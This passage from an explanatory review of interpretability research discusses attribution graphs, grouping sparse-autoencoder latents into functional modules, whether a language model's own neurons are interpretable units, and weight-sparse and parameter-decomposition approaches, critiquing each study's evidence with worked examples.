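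Five prompts are a small sample, and reading only the strongest latent is a strict test, since several weaker ones might jointly explain a prediction. The failure still matters because the aim was to explain ordinary predictions rather than a task chosen in advance. The researchers suspected that the problem came from training autoencoders on one layer at a time, and that cross-layer transcoders would do better. Cross-layer transcoders do give shorter and clearer graphs, but Lange and colleagues' results suggest that some of the clarity may come from leaving out steps in the model's computation.

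Even if every single-prompt graph were accurate, adding them up would not necessarily give a map of the model. Each graph relies on error terms and attention patterns recorded on its own prompt, and these are wrong for any other prompt. Averaging edges across prompts also hides when each one applies. If a latent raises another latent's score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, because different attention heads carry the information, its average effect is zero.

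To get a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues weighted each fixed connection by how active its two latents are together. For a source latent s and a target latent t with a fixed weight V between them, the result is

V × E[f_s f_t] / E[f_t],

where E is the average over a large sample of text. Suppose that the target has the value 1 whenever it fires:

| Fixed weight V | Source latent when the target fires | Result |
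|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | always has the value 50 | 1 |
| 2 | has the value 5 in 1% of cases | 0.1 |
| −5 | never fires, because it silences the target | 0 |

The weakest connection ranks first, and the strong inhibitory one disappears. Ameisen and colleagues saw many tiny weights rise to the top in this way. The formula also covers only direct paths through the residual stream, so it leaves out everything attention heads carry between positions.

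For two-digit addition, where the connections were clear, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 possible problems and restricted the map to latents active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 latents in their smaller model. Researchers can't list every possible input for ordinary language, so a similar map depends on which texts they sample and how they group the latents that respond.

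## Can latents be grouped into larger functional units?

A map of a whole model would be easier to read if its nodes were groups of latents that work together instead of millions of individual latents. Hierarchical autoencoders build in some grouping during training, but most researchers look for groups afterwards. Whether such groups exist depends on modularity, which means that a network's parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. The autoencoder's loss rewards sparsity but not modularity, so its latents may be sparse without falling into groups.

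Suppose a dictionary has six latents and every text activates exactly two of them. Two latents interact when both are active, because the next MLP layer receives both. In one model, the only pairs that occur are those within {1, 2, 3} and within {4, 5, 6}, while in another, every pair occurs. Within each model, all pairs that occur are equally common.

| | Pairs within two groups | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
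| Different pairs that occur | 6 | 15 |
| L0 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of texts on which each latent fires | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interactions inside a group, after splitting the latents into two threes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 15 |

The two dictionaries are equally sparse, but the second model has no groups. Many clustering algorithms would still return two groups if set to find two.

Latents in real dictionaries interact a lot. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much each active latent contributes to the input of each MLP neuron in a small model trained on children's stories. On average, the largest contribution made up only 30% of the total absolute contribution. A training penalty on all the other contributions raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a somewhat stronger penalty, using only the largest latent at each neuron kept 63% of the performance that the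 full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. Training can therefore reduce interactions as well as the number of active latents, but this penalty weakens interactions everywhere rather than organising them into groups.

### Similar directions and shared texts

The simplest way to form groups is to compare decoder directions, which is how Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circles of days and months. Latents with similar directions may be near-duplicates, or they may cover neighbouring stretches of one curve. Bhalla and colleagues compare the second case to place cells in an animal's hippocampus. Each of these cells fires in one part of the animal's surroundings, so only the pattern across many cells gives the location. Latents with dissimilar directions can also belong to one unit. In the earlier example, latents for Monday and Thursday point in nearly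 opposite directions, although both belong to the same circle.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped latents by whether they fire in the same stretches of text, then checked whether the groups also share directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer fired in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of latents, they computed several measures of co-firing. The one that agreed best with the directions was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

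phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers in which only one does, and n₀₀ is the number in which neither does. A clustering algorithm then divided the latents into groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mostly for scientific papers.

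Latents in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions. The overlap between the lobes and clusters based only on direction was 954 standard deviations higher than when the labels were shuffled. A classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction much better than from a random direction. These controls rule out chance, but they don't show whether the latents in a lobe work together in the model or only respond to the same topics in the text.

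Suppose that 20 of 100 blocks contain code. Two latents each fire in 10 of those 20 blocks and nowhere else, and they overlap in 5, as we would expect if they were unrelated within code. Over all 100 blocks, phi is (5 × 85 − 5 × 5) / 900 = 0.44, but within the code blocks it is 0. The two latents could therefore end up in the same lobe just because both fire only on code. A better control would shuffle each latent's firing among blocks from the same type of document and check whether any lobes remain. Li and colleagues also didn't ablate the lobes, so their results show how the latents follow the subject matter of the text, but not whether the model processes each subject in a separate part.

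### Modules tested by ablation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested groups of latents by ablation. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples about other countries. In each layer, they kept every latent that was among the five most active on at least one token. They connected two latents in neighbouring layers if their values across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each set of latents that remained connected formed a module. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the output when ablated.

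In this example, one module seemed to represent China and another the idea of a capital. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China module and amplified one for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja". When they replaced the capital module with one for languages, it answered "Chinese". They tried such swaps on differently worded questions and counted how often the model gave the intended new answer:

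| Modules replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (such as China) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as capital) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, changing only the most influential latent of each module gave 83%, 83% and 75%. The modules were fairly specific, except those for verbs. Ablating country modules left answers about other countries intact and lowered translation accuracy to 93%, while ablating verb modules lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

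The swaps are good evidence that the modules carry information the model uses, but weaker evidence that the latents in a module perform different parts of a computation. Two latents that fire only on the token "China" in a short prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other text. A module for China might therefore be a single feature that persists in the residual stream and is detected again by each layer's autoencoder. One could test this by ablating the module's latents in one layer and checking whether those in later layers recover. When Deng and colleagues tried their approach on transcoders, which represent only what each MLP adds, it succeeded in about 27% of translation swaps. This would fit the single-feature explanation, but they ran the experiment only as a proof of concept.

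They also selected the modules by hand. For country facts, they chose the modules whose ablation changed the answers in the most sensible way, and for the other tasks they merged several modules. The success rates therefore measure how well selected modules work, not how often the procedure finds a usable one. The comparison with single latents doesn't control for how many latents the researchers changed.

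### Merging nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs provide more evidence for grouping latents, because they include estimated connections as well as activity. Ameisen and colleagues merge nodes by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter matters here, so they treat the three latents as one. In other graphs, they merge latents that fire in similar contexts or promote similar tokens, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering by decoder directions and by the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

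Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model. It reads a short description of each latent, and it also sees the prompt and the likely answers. To score a group, they asked a language model to use the group's description to pick its one member out of ten latents:

| Grouping | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Random groups | 22% |
| Groups made by people | 67% |
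| Automatic groups, using the 50 most influential latents | 81% |

The test favours the automatic groups because it scores them using descriptions of the latents, which the language model also used to form the groups. More convincingly, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. But Patel and colleagues ignore how latents influence one another, and on arithmetic their groups were too coarse to show the known structure. The groups therefore mainly reflect shared meaning, although latents that share a meaning often also share a role in simple factual questions.

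Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used stricter controls. They ran each latent on a few related prompts and applied fixed rules to decide its role, such as detecting a word or promoting one. Latents with the same role and name formed a group. In the graph for Dallas and Austin, this put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups. They then tried to change the answer from one state's capital to another's, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Their groups succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random sets with the same number of latents in each layer and 4.2% for sets of the most influential latents. A human grouping was available only for swaps towards Austin, where the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38.

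In three of Birardi and Paulo's four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence that a group's latents belong together, and redirecting it to a specific alternative is much better evidence. Redirection still doesn't always show that the latents work together at an intermediate step, because some groups consist of latents that promote the answer itself. Birardi and Paulo also didn't compare their groups with groups from another clustering method.

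Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, came closest to grouping parts by what they do. They used MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the method also works with latents. For each neuron, they estimate how much every token in the prompt contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Comparing two neurons gives one cosine similarity for inputs, s_in, and one for outputs, s_out. After setting negative values to zero, they combine them as

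similarity = 2 s_in s_out / (s_in + s_out).

With s_in = 0.9 and s_out = 0.3, the combined similarity is 0.45, while a simple average would give 0.6. If two neurons push the output in opposite directions, their similarity is 0, even if their inputs are very alike. As a result, this method almost never groups neurons with opposite effects, whereas simpler clustering did so for 10–23% of pairs.

Ablating a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while most other groups had little effect. In a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous medical advice, switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%.

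These groups affect the output in ways that match their labels, but they aren't clearly separate. The silhouette score compares how close members are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group, and 1 means perfect separation. Arora and colleagues report 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. They also chose the number of groups themselves. Their groups might therefore be a convenient way to divide a continuous range of roles.

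### Do groups survive a change of context?

If a set of latents is a unit of the model, much of it should reappear when the same concept occurs in a slightly different context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. Putting "yellow" before "shovel", for example, should add some latents but keep most of those already active at "shovel". Instead, 20–60% of the original latents typically dropped out. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth.

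This is partly because the information had moved to a different position or layer. The researchers applied the autoencoder from the layer where a latent was missing to all the earlier layers. About 60% of the latents missing in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun. The share was lower for early and late layers. At the point of loss, about 80% of these latents had scores near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative, so nothing seemed to be actively suppressing them.

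Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka autoencoders showed similar trends. The test also puts TopK autoencoders at a disadvantage, because their new latents necessarily displace old ones. But on artificial data, wide enough autoencoders kept the original latents when the researchers added a second feature, so the failure isn't inevitable.

These results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found the same China module in questions about its capital and its currency, but the two studies selected latents differently. Deng and colleagues used only the most active latents and similarly worded prompts, whereas the shovel test included every active latent, even weak ones that a small change can switch off. The strongest latents may persist while the rest of the set changes. Nobody has tested whether modules like Deng's persist when adjectives are added.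 Until someone does, it is safer to define a group by the latents that recur across many contexts than by those active in one.

### What makes several parts one unit?

The methods disagree partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a functional unit. One criterion is that the parts are used together. This is easy to measure, but as the lobes show, it can reflect topics in the text. It is also weak evidence of how the parts are connected. For example, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer into blocks and trains the network to use one block per input, but leaves the weights unconstrained. The blocks specialise in use but don't have to form weakly connected clusters.

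A second criterion is that the parts are connected to each other. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looks for directions with few interactions and counts how many connections a network needs to keep 99.9% accuracy. In the attention layer of a network trained on modular addition, its directions seemed to interact more sparsely than principal components, but the results for the MLP depended on the random seed. A network with few connections may still not divide into modules. Six latents in a ring have six connections, as many as the two separate groups in the first example, but splitting the ring always cuts at least two of them. Raw weights can also mislead, since Ameisen and colleagues found large ones between latents that never fire together. Anyone clustering components of the weights would also have to work out which connections the model uses.

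Parts might instead count as a unit if they are learned together. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that a penalty on connections can make a network trained on several tasks develop functional modules that nobody designed, and tracks this specialisation through training. The criterion is harder to apply to latents in a language model, because separate dictionaries for each stage of training would differ partly by chance, as they do between random seeds. Unrelated abilities can also appear at the same stage, although grouping parts by how they respond to changes in the data could help separate them.

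Joint ablation tests more directly whether latents work together. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), with a and b both 1, removing either latent lowers the output by 0.5. Removing both also lowers it by 0.5, whereas the separate effects add up to 1.0, so the latents interact. If two latents only share a topic, their effects should add up. But 20 latents have more than a million subsets, so a complete test soon becomes impractical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that its much simpler measure gives qualitatively similar results to a more thorough one of this kind.

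Joint ablation doesn't settle what counts as a functional unit either. Several latents that each raise the score of "Austin" may not interact, yet most researchers would group them because they have the same function. Whether latents belong together can also depend on the prompt. The three latents for "digital" have the same function in an acronym, where only the first letter matters, but may have different functions in a sentence about digital cameras.

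## Could the model's own neurons serve instead?

Any grouping of latents inherits the faults of the dictionary, because nobody can group a latent that training failed to find. Neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the model itself. Using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training, and two researchers who study the same model study the same neurons.

Researchers gave up on neurons because most of them seemed impossible to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three reasons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, a model's representation of a concept seems to change between layers, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons. Neurons also seemed less suitable for describing circuits, because Marks and colleagues had needed many more neurons than latents to account for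 subject-verb agreement.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this gap to what earlier comparisons counted as neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector rather than the neurons inside the layer. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, these output coordinates have no special meaning.

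Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the study, has 14,336 neurons per layer, and each layer's output has 4,096 coordinates. A firing neuron changes nearly all of these coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates may need thousands of them to describe what one neuron does. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller.

Latents still had a slight advantage, which disappeared with a better attribution method. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several points and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. In most current models, a neuron's value is

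a = z s(z) × v,

where z and v are two weighted sums of the MLP's input and s(z) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream. RelP treats s(z), the attention patterns and the normalisation factors as constants when it computes gradients. Suppose that z = 2 and v = 3, so that s(z) is 0.88 and a is 5.3. Multiplying z by its gradient gives 5.3, and so does multiplying v by its gradient. RelP halves both, so that the two contributions add up to the neuron's value. The ordinary gradient would give 6.5 for z alone.

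For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated it. Circuits of latents were no sparser at the same performance. Neurons also did well when the attribution method used only one sentence from each pair, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come with a matching sentence that differs in one word.

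The latents came from LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues could often remove LlamaScope latents with little effect, so a better dictionary might have given better results. But Arora and colleagues report that additional results on two Gemma 2 models, using Google's autoencoders, support the same conclusion.

They also traced the prompt about Dallas in the chat version of Llama. They picked 23 of the 257 influential neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions, and these neurons fell into six groups much like those in Claude. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

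However, most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained, and the connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. Reaching 80% faithfulness on subject-verb agreement took about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons. Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits vary more between prompts than latent circuits do. Using neurons avoids the dictionary's errors, but the circuit is still too large for a person to understand.

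### Are neurons mixtures of unrelated things?

Neurons could make good circuits even if each had several unrelated functions. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks few neurons are like this. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

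According to Cammarata, a neuron comes to detect more things during training, each related to something it already detected. He calls this recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined two unrelated patterns.

If a network uses superposition, it puts unrelated features into one neuron because they rarely occur together. Many other combinations would have worked equally well, so the particular combination reveals little, and researchers would have to untangle the neurons before they could study the network. If Cammarata is right, they can study the network directly, and each neuron's range of responses is informative.

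His most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, retrained the model at the same size on the same data, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed up to 300-fold in size. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, but he didn't see neurons that combined cars with something unrelated. He also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and found that no later neuron uses that combination.

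Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. A neuron's activity can be negative because v in the formula above can be negative, and the neuron then pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction.

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the exact shares depend on where researchers set the thresholds. The shares also depend on counting poles instead of whole neurons, since a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two sides were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

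It is harder to decide whether the things a neuron responds to are related. One neuron that responded to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but on closer inspection it was often firing just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation. This explanation is plausible, but someone who examines a neuron long enough may find a link between almost any two things. A good control would be to mix real neurons with artificial ones, each made by combining texts from two unrelated neurons, and ask raters who don't know which is which to look for a common theme in each neuron's texts.

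The opposite mistake is also possible because, as a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a model may use concepts that people don't recognise. For example, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics could read the texts that activate a direction for entropy and see no pattern.

Shone and Dunlap partly avoid this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires in connection with both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it promotes "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

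They also question the other two reasons for giving up on neurons. A neuron's output meant roughly the same thing when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts can therefore involve many neurons and still be interpretable.

### Testing neurons in a larger model

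*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is Goodfire's technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In addition to these, a shared expert is always on.

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons the model needs at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This left the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and which neurons these were changed with the text. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

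The model therefore needs few expert neurons at a time to predict ordinary text, but this doesn't show that the weak activations are useless. Loss is an average over many tokens, and a small increase can correspond to a considerable loss of capability, as with GPT-4's reconstructed activations. Cammarata notes that neurons seem to respond to more kinds of things when researchers include weak activations. The result also doesn't rule out superposition, which works best when features are rarely active, so a network that relied on it could also have only a few strong neurons at a time.

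Tigges and colleagues ran a second, more direct test of how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This is better evidence against arbitrary mixtures, though it mainly concerns strong activations.

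Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. A language model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes this fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still separate most of its passages from random ones, but not from passages about Utah.

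Accuracy can also look better than it would in practice. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 10,000, and the language model wrongly predicts strong firing in 5% of the others, the model would produce about 500 false alarms for each correct detection.

A stricter test is simulation, in which a language model predicts the neuron's value at each token from the description, and these predictions replace the real values. The researchers compared the result with removing the neuron. Within the range of strong activations, the predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of this, the predictions would undo about 0.006. The descriptions also helped to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Together, these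 results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what strongly activates a neuron, but they don't show that the descriptions cover everything else it does.

Two weeks later, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far the result on sparsity generalises. They took 23 open models, allowed the loss of each to rise by the same 2.9%, and counted how many neurons they had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number that they needed increased in every family without experts:

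| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's test left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in its count, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it needed to keep 12% for the same rise in loss.

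They also suspected that the router makes expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on it.

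Arora and colleagues' small circuits are consistent with the large number of neurons per token, because the circuits only have to explain a choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve everything the model predicts. Preserving all of those predictions is closer to understanding the whole model, and the task grows with the model even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

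The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, argues that explanations are most useful when they predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neurons on patterns the model must learn within the prompt, as well as on gibberish, jailbreaks and system prompts.

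An account based on neurons also leaves out attention. Attention heads compute which positions to attend to by comparing directions in the residual stream, and they have no neurons of their own. Arora and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, as is usual in attribution graphs. The line-breaking mechanism in Claude depends on heads that rotate one curve to align it with another, so even a complete list of neuron descriptions would omit a central step.

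In practice, neurons seem to have some of the same weaknesses as latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, without anyone having to train a dictionary first.

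### The case for superposition

Goodfire's results weaken the argument that neurons are too mixed to study, but superposition may still be common elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. She doubts that the neurons also use superposition, because the interference would add up and correcting it probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

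If she is right, neurons would be reasonable units for describing what MLP layers do. Researchers would still need to separate overlapping directions to understand what the residual stream contains, and many sparse autoencoders operate there.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give direct evidence that neurons can end up in superposition. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time, then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons in the original, and one combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

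This shows that compression can produce the arbitrary-looking mixtures that the superposition hypothesis describes, even with features learned from natural language. But the smaller MLP had to copy features that another network had already separated. A network that learns from text could instead learn fewer, broader features, as Cammarata says his smaller image models did.

Older image models also provide evidence against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components describe AlexNet more completely than neurons do and are easier to interpret. Cammarata might attribute this to an outdated architecture, as he does with InceptionV1. The result would then be weak evidence about current language models, but it shows that neurons aren't automatically the right units.

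Training the same language model with different random seeds could help to decide between the two views. If neurons combine features arbitrarily, the combinations should differ between runs, and raters who don't know where the combinations came from should find them no more related than random pairs. If neurons extend their responses to related features, the combinations should make sense in every run, even if they aren't identical. Saved copies from different stages of training could also show whether a new response develops from an earlier one or appears independently.

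Another option is to look for later layers that read a feature from a combination of neurons, each of which has a different main function. Finding one would be strong evidence for superposition, particularly if changing the combination had the expected effect and changing the neurons individually did not. Cammarata says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this kind since the one with the car and the dogs. Few researchers have looked for one in large language models, though, so the absence isn't very informative yet. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate of 90%.

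### Training models to have simple circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its parts are easier to separate. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, limits how many latents are active but not how many other latents each one affects.

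The researchers then pruned these models and ordinary, dense ones to the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. Among models with similar loss on ordinary text, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit's nodes severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted, but greater accuracy required more edges.

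Even single weights may be interpretable in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this on a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the tests, far more than in the dense models, so the explanations don't simply carry over to ordinary models.

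Sparsity has a cost, because a model with few connections needs more capacity elsewhere to predict text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues measured a similar cost in their model, which restricts active neurons instead of weights. To match its loss, a dense model needed an MLP only one eighth as wide. Across 35 models, they found that the loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

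where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and K is the number active at once. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. That is a moderate price, but all of these models have five layers and learned only from short children's stories.

The restriction made neurons much easier to interpret. A language model described 100 neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict whether new texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss. Accuracy was only 66.7% for a dense model with MLPs as wide as the sparse model's, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

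The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Some responded to single words, one to hunger, and others promoted verbs. Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its usual value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same 95%, and the median circuit had 12.

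### Do the findings apply to ordinary models?

A model with known parts is most useful for testing other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one MLP layer of their model, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. They compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly four times the transcoder's.

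The autoencoder failed under nearly ideal conditions. Every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list small enough to fit in its dictionary, so it is hard to blame the failure on a wrong assumption about the data. The transcoder had an advantage because it has the same form as the sparse MLP, but it still did better than the autoencoder when the researchers changed the number of active latents or used other designs, including Matryoshka.

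This ranking of the two methods seems more likely than the small circuits to carry over to ordinary models. If an autoencoder can't reliably find the parts of a layer that fits its assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to find them in a layer that may not. The transcoder's better score is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because a dense MLP may not have a sparse set of parts to find.

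To connect the two kinds of model more directly, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse model together with bridges, linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. During training, any mixture of sparse and dense layers had to produce good predictions. Researchers could then look for a circuit in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

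However, good predictions don't guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way. A sparse layer, like an unfaithful transcoder, could replace a dense one by producing a suitable output through different steps. The bridges would be more convincing if changes inside the sparse model repeatedly predicted the effects of the corresponding changes in the dense one, including on tasks that weren't used to train the bridges.

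The gap between the two kinds of model may also narrow as architectures change. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs already favour sparse neurons, because gated MLPs may let a model store more features without denser activity, and mixture-of-experts models use only part of each layer for any token. There is reason for caution, though, because inneratom-ai found that larger models needed more neurons in total even though they used a smaller share of them.

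## Can the weights be decomposed instead of the activations?

A model's activations change with every text, but its weights stay the same. If researchers could divide the weights into parts with separate functions, one list of parts would apply to every text. Neurons already divide up the weights of an MLP layer, but this division doesn't cover attention, and many computations involve several neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead write the weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input.

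For example, a model may have stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all the model's weights. Removing this vector from the weights should change the output on a text that requires the fact and make no difference on other texts.

### From full-size components to rank-one subcomponents

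Braun and colleagues split a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few directions in few layers. Their method of January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons.

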